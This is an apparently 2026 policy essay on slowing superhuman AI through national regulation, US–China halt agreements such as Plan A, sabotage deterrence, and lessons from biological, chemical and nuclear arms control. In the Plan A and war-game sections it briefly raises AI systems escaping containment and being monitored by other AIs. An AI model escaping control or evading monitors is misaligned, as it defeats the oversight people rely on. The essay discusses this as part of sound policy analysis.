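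Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies could use safety concerns to win rules that keep competitors out. As vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, he is helping to examine whether existing liability law could hold these companies responsible for harm. Relying on existing law would avoid creating a new licensing agency, but courts usually decide liability after the harm has happened, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

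Officials can interfere without a new law, as they did when they used an existing one to stop Fable. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may be able to act only through one-off private letters, which leave the industry and the public guessing about the threat. Amodei wants any law that lets the government block models to protect companies against political favouritism. Such a law could require officials to publish their reasons, apply the same test to every developer and defend their decisions in court.

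Those protections take time, which a government may not have late in a takeoff. A law could let an order to stop a dangerous training run take effect at once but expire after a few weeks unless a court upheld it. A company that officials had singled out unfairly would then lose a few weeks of training.

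## Rival countries and international agreements

American law can slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not a developer in China. How much the United States could gain by slowing down alone therefore depends on how far ahead it is and on what China does in the meantime.

### What the United States could gain alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in raw capability. Amodei puts the lead at six to twelve months. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months during an American pause. These figures are rough, because nobody can compare the unreleased models on both sides.

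If China kept up its present pace, the United States could delay the frontier by no more than its lead. Suppose the lead is six months. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would catch up in six months and then move ahead. If the Americans slowed to half speed instead, China would take a year to catch up, during which the Americans would make six months' progress. Either choice would delay the frontier by six months.

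The AI Futures Project expects a longer delay, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms and from seeing which research directions pay off. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's Daniel Kokotajlo says that others invested heavily in coding agents because everyone could see that Anthropic was doing so and that the agents were starting to work. He also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies, though he admits there is little public information about this. His group estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up, which implies that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its current speed.

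A milder American rule could last longer before China caught up. Kokotajlo tentatively suggests making companies spend 80% of their compute on customers and 20% on research and training. Research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Suppose the American lead is six months and half of China's progress depends on America's. If American progress slowed by 50%, China's would slow by 25%, and China would catch up in two years. If American progress slowed by 25%, China would take four years. In both cases the frontier would end up 12 months behind where it would have been without the rule, so the milder rule would spread the same delay over a longer period.

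China might not slow down this much. A developer that is behind can keep copying what the leader has already released, so it would run short of things to copy mainly as it caught up. A Chinese developer with capable automated researchers would also depend less on American ideas, so the effect of an American slowdown on China could fade during a takeoff. If American companies protected their secrets better, China would learn less from them however fast they moved, and an American slowdown would hold China back less.

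A slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security, and the AI Futures Project thinks this might leave them with a larger lead at the superhuman level than a race would. The group says the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. But it thinks American regulation alone can delay superhuman AI by at most a year or so, while an international agreement could delay it by years or even decades.

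### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues have drafted the full text of an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft limits training, chips and research instead.

The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the current leaders use. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written, on-site approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Many of these are openly available, so governments could not stop people from using them but might prevent large improvements. Within 120 days, members would have to move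 every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored facility.

The research ban goes further than most proposals. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, though research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because better algorithms would gradually make the compute limits useless. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result to about a seventh, roughly two years of ordinary progress. They think governments could police the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this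 research.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other countries could later join. If the council ordered an inspection, a country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would therefore rely heavily on its own intelligence services to detect violations by the other.

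Under the final means of enforcement, a member with credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without the council's approval. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres, and they could also target countries that never joined. The member would normally have to try sanctions and other pressure first, and would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

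The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Even then, other countries could attack its data centres if it tried to build superintelligence.

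One assumption behind the draft may already be weaker. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research, so they focused on preventing new training. They warned that if models could substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would be more invasive. A year later, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work by itself. A halt adopted now would probably have to restrict the use of existing models as well.

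### Plan A: superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a different agreement, called Plan A, through a year-by-year scenario that is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

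The two governments make the deal in the late 2020s. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and move existing ones into data centres that each side can audit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports part of this, concluding that governments could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

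In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. This pause comes in the middle of the takeoff, whereas Scher and colleagues would stop before it began. Companies can still use the AI systems for business, and vast numbers of copies work on alignment. The data centres are designed so that the systems cannot escape, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. If researchers have not solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue.

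Plan A also requires companies to publish their research as it happens, including how they train their models and what runs on their research clusters. Conversations with customers stay private, and companies do not publish the trained models themselves. Kokotajlo argues that rivals and outside scientists would notice dangerous work almost immediately, whereas an auditor visiting monthly could miss what happened between visits. Publication would also help other companies and countries catch up. He considers this an advantage, because no single company or government would then control the most powerful AI.

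The agreement allows countries to keep building data centres, so if it collapsed after several years, each side could race ahead with far more compute than before. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is a year from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029. By 2033, with more chips and further progress, it might be only a month away.

To reduce this danger, each side would be able to destroy the other's new data centres. One method is a kill switch that would let American chips work only while they received codes from China, and Chinese chips only while they received codes from the United States. The other is to build in third countries, for example American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them more easily. Kokotajlo expects staff would then destroy the chips to keep them from the enemy. He wants to avoid a situation where China's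 only way to stop an American project would be to fire missiles at data centres near Washington, which could start a world war.

The agreement would have to restrain economic rivalry too. Alexander calculates that if AI made the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow about ninefold within ten years. In the scenario, countries limit growth to one doubling a year by capping and trading compute.

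| | Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research that advances general AI | AI above a shared ceiling and rapid self-improvement |
| Where AI stops | Before it can automate AI research | At the level of top human experts, from the mid-2030s |
| How long | Possibly decades | About a decade, or longer if alignment takes longer |
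| What ends the restraint | Years of success in alignment, expert agreement and controls on misuse | Confidence that AI is fully aligned, around 2040 in the scenario |
| Frontier research | Restricted or illegal | Public |
| Last resort | Sabotage or military strikes | Destroying the other side's new data centres |

### Objections to the two agreements

The most important difference between the proposals is whether AI should help solve alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs could solve it quickly, and they do not think people could be confident that such systems were honest. Kokotajlo thinks ten years of purely human research would probably not be enough. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could finish in a few years. Under Plan A, human researchers would have years to test whether the AIs were trustworthy.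 Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopted the plan.

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would avoid that gamble, but if it lasted decades, governments would have more time to abandon it. Alexander's main reason for aiming at about ten years is that past arms-control agreements collapsed. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until a computer of the size a university might own could train dangerous AI, and by then no government could check what all the others were doing.

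Hidden chips also limit how long an agreement could work. The AI Futures Project assumes that a country might conceal 1.5% of its AI compute, and calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with it. A deal that began in 2029 would have to last 11 years to reach 2040, so the margin is small. Kokotajlo argues that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with so little compute, today's leading companies could do it in a few months, and the present race would be even more dangerous. This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, but it is less reassuring about the hold in the mid-2030s, when the secret project could keep advancing while the open ones stood still.

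One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that researchers would probably discover an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that sharing their results would make this happen sooner. He wanted to restrict such knowledge and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The group replied that its plan already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that banning discussion would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader pointed out that even if secrecy kept such an algorithm from everyone except the two governments, each could still run it without telling the other.

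A third reader suggested restricting the supply of chips instead. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, and the reader thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Restricting chips would also reduce the overhang, because countries would have less new compute to race with if the deal failed. The AI Futures Project is open to stricter approaches and says a longer shutdown, which it calls Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

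The threat to destroy data centres may not be credible. If China broke the rules and the United States disabled China's new data centres, China would do the same in return, and both economies would suffer. Kokotajlo intends the threat to be damaging to carry out, so that neither country uses it in a quarrel over tariffs. But the damage would grow as the economy came to depend on AI. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037, and a "citizen's dividend" linked to compute supports the rest. An American president who destroyed Chinese data centres would then risk most voters' income. China might therefore expect the president to tolerate a moderate violation.

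The draft by Scher and colleagues raises fears about state power, and they concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise AI infrastructure and track researchers. They argue that the present race threatens freedom more, because whoever first built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps a group of one to ten people, might hold unrivalled power. Narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries could reduce the danger of abuse, but a halt lasting decades would also give governments more time to expand those powers.

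### Whether the two governments would want a deal

Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5% to 20%. Each government has a reason to wait. Kokotajlo thinks that China's leaders probably do not take loss of control very seriously and believe they will win in the long run. He expects them to become more interested in an agreement if they conclude that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead until superintelligence arrives, because an enforced tie would then look better to them than losing. He thinks the United States is more likely to take loss of control seriously, but that its lead also gives it more reason to feel safe carrying on. He is unsure which country would be harder to persuade, but leans towards the United States.

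A worsening race could therefore make China more willing to negotiate and the United States less so. Fear of losing control of AI would give both countries a reason to slow down, regardless of which was ahead. Kokotajlo adds that people in both countries should fear a leader or company using superintelligence to take permanent power, and that other countries should fear whichever of the two wins.

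American export controls on chips may have made an agreement harder to reach. Kokotajlo mainly worries that they encourage smuggling, so even the Chinese government may not know where all of China's chips are. If it later wanted a deal, it could not prove that it had declared them all. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

His group has run about 100 war games in which people play the governments and companies involved. In many, though not most, the United States and China agreed to a drastic shutdown, but often only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. The games illustrate how an agreement could become politically possible too late to help, but they are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, because the players knew they were in a game about AI risk.

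The writer Richard Ngo argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than competition between the United States and China. Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario conceded too much by assuming that the United States would regulate only if China did too, since many Americans already want strict rules. He would start with American regulation and seek a deal if China then raced ahead.

Another reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the scenario ignored the most likely political response, a US government takeover of the AI companies. The reader argued that a government that believed superintelligence was coming would not leave it in private hands. Nationalisation would make it easier for a president to promise China a slowdown, because the government would run the laboratories itself. But it would also remove the competing companies that Plan A relies on to keep power dispersed.

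### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without signing an agreement. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert cyberattacks to ruin a training run, for example, and go as far as bombing data centres. A government that expected this would not make the attempt. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because the one attacked would strike back.

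The three authors argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Longterm Wiki reports objections from critics at several research organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and RAND. These critics say that states may not see a dangerous project in time, that nobody has defined what would justify an attack, and that sabotage could escalate into war.

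The first objection is especially serious for a takeoff driven by software. A rival can see a data centre from space, but not whether the automated researchers inside have just doubled the efficiency of their algorithms. In Chan and colleagues' example, the last doublings take only weeks. A nuclear attack is obvious once it begins, but a state that relied on sabotage would have to act before the danger was clear. The other side might see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack on a civilian industry. Bombing a data centre would also not destroy a stolen copy of the model stored elsewhere.

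Supporters reply that deterrence could lead to agreements on verification, since a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show its rivals that its projects are harmless. Scher and colleagues' draft and Plan A both rely on the same threat but are meant to make it more predictable. The draft sets out when a country may attack and what would make it stop, and Plan A would replace missiles with kill switches. Without such rules, the threat of sabotage might slow an open race, but it would also encourage each country to hide and protect its data centres, making a later agreement harder to verify.

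### The dialogue so far and the role of other countries

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so it is unclear how far the two sides agree on the subject of the talks. They planned another exchange by November.

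Neither measure limits AI development. Scher and colleagues imagine their agreement growing in stages. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other in advance about major training runs, and exchange confidential information once a year about their most consequential AI systems. They would negotiate a training ban in the third. Judged against this plan, the two countries have taken an early step and still have most of the work to do. Advance notice of training runs would be a useful next test, because each government could check the other's declarations against its own intelligence.

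Some countries have more influence over AI than their own AI companies suggest, because the chip industry depends on them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow only members to buy AI chips and the equipment to make them, so it would depend on Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation. Withholding equipment would do little to slow a takeoff already under way on existing chips. It would matter more for an agreement meant to last ten years or longer, since AI chips typically wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

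Countries without a chip industry could offer land and electricity. Luisa Rodriguez, interviewing Kokotajlo on 80,000 Hours, doubted that Canadians would welcome huge Chinese data centres that might become targets in a conflict. Kokotajlo replied that the United States and China could choose other hosts, and that a country such as Mongolia might accept for part ownership and the right to see what the data centres were doing. A host would then have some say over AI it could not build itself. It would also have to trust the two powers to seize or disable the buildings without fighting over them.

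Writers disagree about how much say countries other than the United States and China should have. Alexander expects them to be close to observers, following the rules in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth, because none could do much with AI alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. If they are right, the agreement would soon need the other countries' consent, or enough pressure to make them comply without it. These countries could also help before any treaty exists, for instance by offering asylum to people who reveal secret AI projects in the United States or China.

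## Biological weapons and other restrained technologies

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a treaty that bans a whole class of dangerous technology. It has 189 members, and biological weapons have not become common in the half-century since it took effect. Yet the Soviet Union, which helped to write the convention, secretly violated it on an enormous scale. Supporters of a treaty on superhuman AI can cite the ban's wide acceptance, though the Soviet violation also gives sceptics an argument.

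### How the ban came about

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those designed to incapacitate people without killing them. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he said that biological warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The National Security Council had concluded after a six-month review that the weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage.

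The United States acted before its rivals had promised anything. It destroyed its biological weapons stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, whereas earlier negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the proposal at first but changed its position in 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the United States.

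Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), describes the convention as the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has no end date, though a member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

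Whether work with germs or toxins violates the convention depends on its purpose. The convention allows them in types and quantities that suit peaceful or protective uses, since researchers need them to develop vaccines and tests. Nixon's order, published by the Office of the Historian as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, similarly limits the American programme to defence but permits research into offensive methods needed to plan defences. An outsider who saw such an experiment could not easily tell what it was for. A rule that let AI companies use their newest models only for safety research would have the same weakness.

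The negotiators also left the convention without inspectors to check compliance or an organisation to employ them. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia used this procedure to accuse the United States of supporting illegal weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation.

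### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet government decided to build a large biological weapons programme at about the time the United States ended its own (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). New techniques for altering genes seemed to make the weapons more promising. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the programme lasted nearly two decades. It used five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover, many of them part of Biopreparat, an ostensibly ordinary pharmaceutical complex.

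In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention but had no right to inspect the site. Outsiders learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

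Mistrust may have encouraged the Soviet violation. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely suggested it had a secret biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake by the United States", because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Nixon's renunciation was genuine, but Soviet leaders had no way to confirm it. Chinese leaders could likewise doubt that an American slowdown in AI was real. Reports from evaluators inside the companies might help, but only if the companies let them publish enough to convince a suspicious foreign government.

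In 1992, after the Cold War ended, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the arrangement broke down before Western experts could enter Russia's main military laboratories. Leitenberg and Zilinskas still thought Russia might have kept parts of an offensive biological weapons programme.

### The long attempt to add inspections

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to verify compliance. According to the encyclopedia entry *Biological Weapons Convention*, the draft would have created an organisation to visit declared sites regularly and investigate suspicious ones. By early 2001 governments still disagreed about export controls and how far the visits should go. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats but could expose the secrets of its biological defence programme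 and its drug companies. AI companies also worry about letting outsiders see their trade secrets.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group. The group's December 2025 session ended without a final report, according to *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) by CBW Events, a service that reports on the treaty's meetings. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on the vast majority of the text by late August 2026. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the group's five remaining working days as 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

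Even an agreement in December would not establish inspections, because the delegates have only been negotiating what future discussions of verification should cover. If they fail to agree, CBW Events doubts that the 2027 review conference could achieve much, because many governments would not want to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates are already wondering whether to work instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

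Governments accuse one another of breaking the ban on biological weapons, and nobody can settle these disputes. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) describes an American assessment that North Korea has a dedicated offensive programme. The same assessment raised concerns about Russia, Iran and China, according to The Washington Times (2025). In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he gave no documented evidence. It adds that members exchange only voluntary annual declarations about their civilian work.

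The lesson for an AI agreement is to settle verification before signing. Once a treaty is in force, a government can refuse inspections and still keep the benefits of membership, and other members have little left to offer it in exchange for accepting them. The biological weapons ban partly supports the view that a weak treaty is better than none, but governments might not have decades to strengthen a weak AI treaty.

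### Why most countries held back

CBW Events (2026) acknowledges that people often call the Biological Weapons Convention weak, but credits it with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators feared. Governments also had other reasons for restraint, which matter for AI because a treaty is easier to keep when its members would gain little by breaking it.

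The United States gave up biological weapons partly because their military value was doubtful. Disease acts slowly and is hard to direct, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It therefore lost little by giving them up, and a worldwide ban could also keep them from poorer states that might have wanted a cheap substitute for a nuclear arsenal. This reason would not apply to superintelligence, because governments expect very capable AI to improve their intelligence work, weapons and economies. They might come to doubt its value if tests kept showing that it did not reliably obey its owners, but they would probably fund work on better control before giving it up.

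Superintelligence could also endanger its user, perhaps even more than biological weapons do. A pathogen can spread back to the country that released it, and the Sverdlovsk leak showed that it can kill people at home even in peacetime. A superintelligence that nobody could control would endanger its owner from the start. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces.

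That argument persuades only governments that believe in the danger, and the Soviet leaders continued their program even after Sverdlovsk. A country without biological weapons is at least safe from its own accidents, but a country that declines to build superintelligence is still in danger if a rival builds an uncontrollable one. If its leaders think their own version would be safer, fear could lead them to race instead of stopping.

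Moral revulsion helped, but Nixon's announcement suggests that it was not enough. He described chemical weapons as repugnant to the conscience of mankind, yet promised only that the United States would not use them first. He went further on biological weapons because, he said, their effects might be uncontrollable. Revulsion also tends to follow experience, as when governments agreed on the Geneva Protocol after the gas attacks of the First World War. Nobody has experienced superintelligence, and many people use its less capable predecessors every day at work. The public might still come to abhor something narrower, such as an AI that its developer deliberately made impossible to shut down.

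Technical difficulty kept others from making biological weapons. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make effective ones. Much of the necessary skill comes from years of laboratory work and is hard to learn from written instructions. Training a frontier model is also so difficult that only a few companies can do it. But a thief who copies a finished model gets much of its makers' skill with it, and new models would become easier to build as AI did more of the engineering. Technical difficulty would therefore give governments some time to agree on limits for superintelligence, but it could not replace those limits for long.

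### Pauses in civilian biology

Biologists have also held back research not meant for weapons. In July 1974 American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that altered bacteria might resist antibiotics or spread genes linked to cancer. Researchers appear to have complied, although no law required it.

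The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the early fears came to look exaggerated.

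Berg and his colleagues had advantages that AI researchers lack. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on the same public funders, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. A scientist who waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a rival, but no company risked losing its market. The Asilomar rules had no effect on secret state laboratories, however, and the Soviet weapons programme was adopting recombinant DNA in the same decade.

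In October 2014, the US government paused new federal funding for experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to transmit among mammals. It also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily, though it later exempted some projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could have continued throughout.

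American policy changed again in July 2026. The new policy is based on the possible consequences of research instead of a limited list of pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The case for a general limit on AI capability is similar. But the policy applies when researchers seek public money. The leading AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so a government would have to regulate them directly.

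In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, thought nobody could make mirror bacteria for at least a decade. But they asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

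Nobody has enforced the restraint on mirror bacteria, and it has no end date. It may still be the closest biological parallel to a halt before superintelligence, because the scientists want to stop before anyone has made the bacteria. They would also give up far less than AI developers would. Researchers can go on studying mirror-image molecules for use in medicines, since the molecules cannot reproduce on their own, and no industry has been built around mirror bacteria. AI developers have already invested heavily in the path towards superhuman systems, and each step produces something they can sell.

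### Chemical weapons, where inspectors can look

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared weapons sites and some ordinary chemical plants. The treaty has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, and the United States finished last, in 2023.

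China is much easier to trust about chemical weapons than about biological weapons because inspections have given other countries evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* reports that China declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997 and that more than 500 OPCW inspections had verified its dismantling by 2024. American officials suspect that China's biological research could also have military uses, but no inspectors can investigate.

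Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have not prevented every violation. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent on British soil in 2018 and toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over a declared stockpile, but the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* mentions the destruction of another 42 munitions there as late as August 2026. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

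Lord Hunt, a former British minister, argues in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that countries can agree on contentious matters. He cites the chemical weapons treaty, which 98% of the world's nations have ratified. The treaty does show that agreement is possible, but membership is weak evidence of compliance, since Syria hid weapons while it was a member.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent for regulating a commercial industry. Chemical companies sell enormous quantities of useful products and have lived with its inspections for almost 30 years. It helps that they don't want to sell nerve agents, because an inspector can verify that there are none without limiting the companies' main business. But with AI, the product that helps a customer write software may also be the system that a regulator wants to keep out of AI research.

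Hidden leftovers would also matter more with superhuman AI. Forty-two munitions could kill many people but could not multiply, whereas the owner of a hidden superhuman model could copy it.

### Nuclear weapons, where inspectors can count

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that biological weapons inspectors would not, because a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either normally takes large industrial facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their records against the nuclear material they have.

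Counting nuclear material can reveal false declarations. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's measurements suggested that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. Detection did not stop North Korea, which later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon in 2006. Inspectors can also miss material and sites they don't know about. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared facilities until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

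The treaty has still coincided with considerable restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but only nine have them today. Miotti presents nuclear control as a model for a ban on superintelligence and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record is weaker support than he suggests, because fear of retaliation and some luck also contributed. The treaty let five countries keep their weapons while others promised not to acquire any, so it is a better precedent for limiting the number of countries with superhuman AI than for a ban that includes the leading countries.

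Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, because they are scarce and the large data centres that hold them are easy to see. In *Persuasion*, Miotti gives the example of a large site in the United Arab Emirates, where outside analysts mapped the construction from freely available images.

But a count of chips becomes less informative every year, because the compute needed for a given AI ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends largely on physics. If it fell at the same rate, an inspector who has to notice a missing kilogram today would have to notice about four missing grams five years from now.

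Inspectors can measure the difference between reactor fuel and weapons material, but AI developers can quickly switch the same chips from serving customers to training a new model.

### How AI compares

The entries for AI in the table describe the position in late 2026, and the judgements in all the rows are approximate.

| Technology | Commercial value | Visible facilities | Capable actors | Danger to the owner | Ease of copying |
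|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None, though ordinary microbiology is valuable | Few clear signs | Many states, few of which tried | High, since disease can spread back | Germs multiply, but skill is hard to transfer |
| Chemical weapons | None, though ordinary chemicals are valuable | Some | Most industrial states | Moderate and mostly local | Low, since each weapon needs more material |
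| Nuclear weapons | None, though nuclear power is valuable | Large plants | Nine armed states and others with the industry | Accidents and retaliation | Very low |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Small, but promising | Ordinary laboratories | Relatively few laboratories | Unknown at the time | High for trained biologists |
| Virus experiments paused in 2014 | Small | Specialised laboratories | A limited number of laboratories | High if a virus escapes | Moderate, since it takes skill |
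| Mirror bacteria | Small | Ordinary laboratories | None yet | Possibly extreme | High once one exists, since it would reproduce |
| Superhuman AI | Very large | Data centres visible, algorithms hidden | None yet, but a few developers are close enough to try | Possibly extreme, but disputed | Very high, since a model is a file |

AI looks easier to restrain than biological weapons because its largest facilities are visible and only a few developers lead the field, but harder because it has more commercial value and is easier to copy. An early limit could take advantage of the small number of developers before copying and better algorithms allow more to join them.

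Countries can restrain a technology even when it has high commercial value. The US nuclear regulator approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although electricity is worth a great deal. Regulation, rising costs and weak demand all held the industry back. France, South Korea and China meanwhile kept building reactors. The United States could accept that because no government expected a foreign lead in reactors to give another country power over it. It would be much less willing to accept a foreign lead in superhuman AI.

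### When the technology can build its successor

The strongest reason to doubt that earlier bans are a guide to regulating AI is that a general AI could do AI research, so whoever broke an agreement might gain a growing advantage. A stock of biological weapons, by contrast, does not help anyone design better ones.

The ban on biological weapons took effect in 1975, but the full extent of the Soviet programme stayed hidden for 14 years, until the first senior defector left in 1989. That is about ten times as long as the 17-month takeoff in Chan and colleagues' example. The rest of the world survived its ignorance partly because the weapons never gave Moscow a decisive advantage, but it might not survive the same ignorance about an AI project.

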